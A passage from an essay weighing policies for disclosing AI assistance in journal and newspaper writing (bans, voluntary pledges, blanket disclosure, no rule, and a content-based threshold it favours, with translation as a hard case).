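A ban is simple to state and suits a publication whose readers want the writer's own prose. But it rules out harmless corrections along with ghostwritten arguments, and it most burdens people writing in a second language. It also gives honest writers no way to use AI openly. A voluntary guarantee avoids some of these problems, because writers who value unassisted prose could make it without imposing it on others. In *Blink if you're human*, the blogger dynomight promises readers that he types every word himself, and argues that the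 promise is evidence that he does because better detectors may one day expose a lie.

If all AI use must be disclosed, no one has to judge which uses are substantial. A writer in Columbia Journalism Review favours this "radical transparency" and suggests icons that link to a fuller explanation. Many participants in Prajod and colleagues' study wanted something similar, a short notice that they could click for details. That would reduce the clutter, but an article would still need a notice even if AI had only fixed two typos.

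Without a disclosure rule, as on The Wall Street Journal's opinion page, authors don't lose readers' trust by disclosing AI use, and editors don't have to check for undisclosed use. But readers can still be suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research in which readers distrusted AI writing when they believed that some texts were AI-written and others weren't. Without notices, readers can't tell which are which, so they also suspect writers who never use AI.

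A threshold based on content seems the best of the four for journals. Authors would have to disclose AI use that added, removed or changed a claim, a qualification, a number or a source, and any use that produced passages, code or figures. They would not have to disclose corrections that changed none of these. Because writers may miss small changes in meaning, the rule should also cover any text in which AI reworded most of the sentences. Authors should keep their chat logs and both the original and edited versions so that editors can check disputed cases.

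Translation is the hardest case for a disclosure rule. An AI translation should leave a paper's claims unchanged even though it replaces every word, and an author with weak English may be unable to check whether it did. A one-line notice is probably justified, because reviewers would then know that an odd phrase may be the translator's error and not the author's.

Newspapers could use the same threshold. Writers would tell the editor privately when they submit a column, and the newspaper would publish a short notice to readers if the column runs. Schnell would have had to disclose his AI use under this rule too, because Claude made figures for the chemistry article and, by his own account, ChatGPT refined some of the column's arguments.
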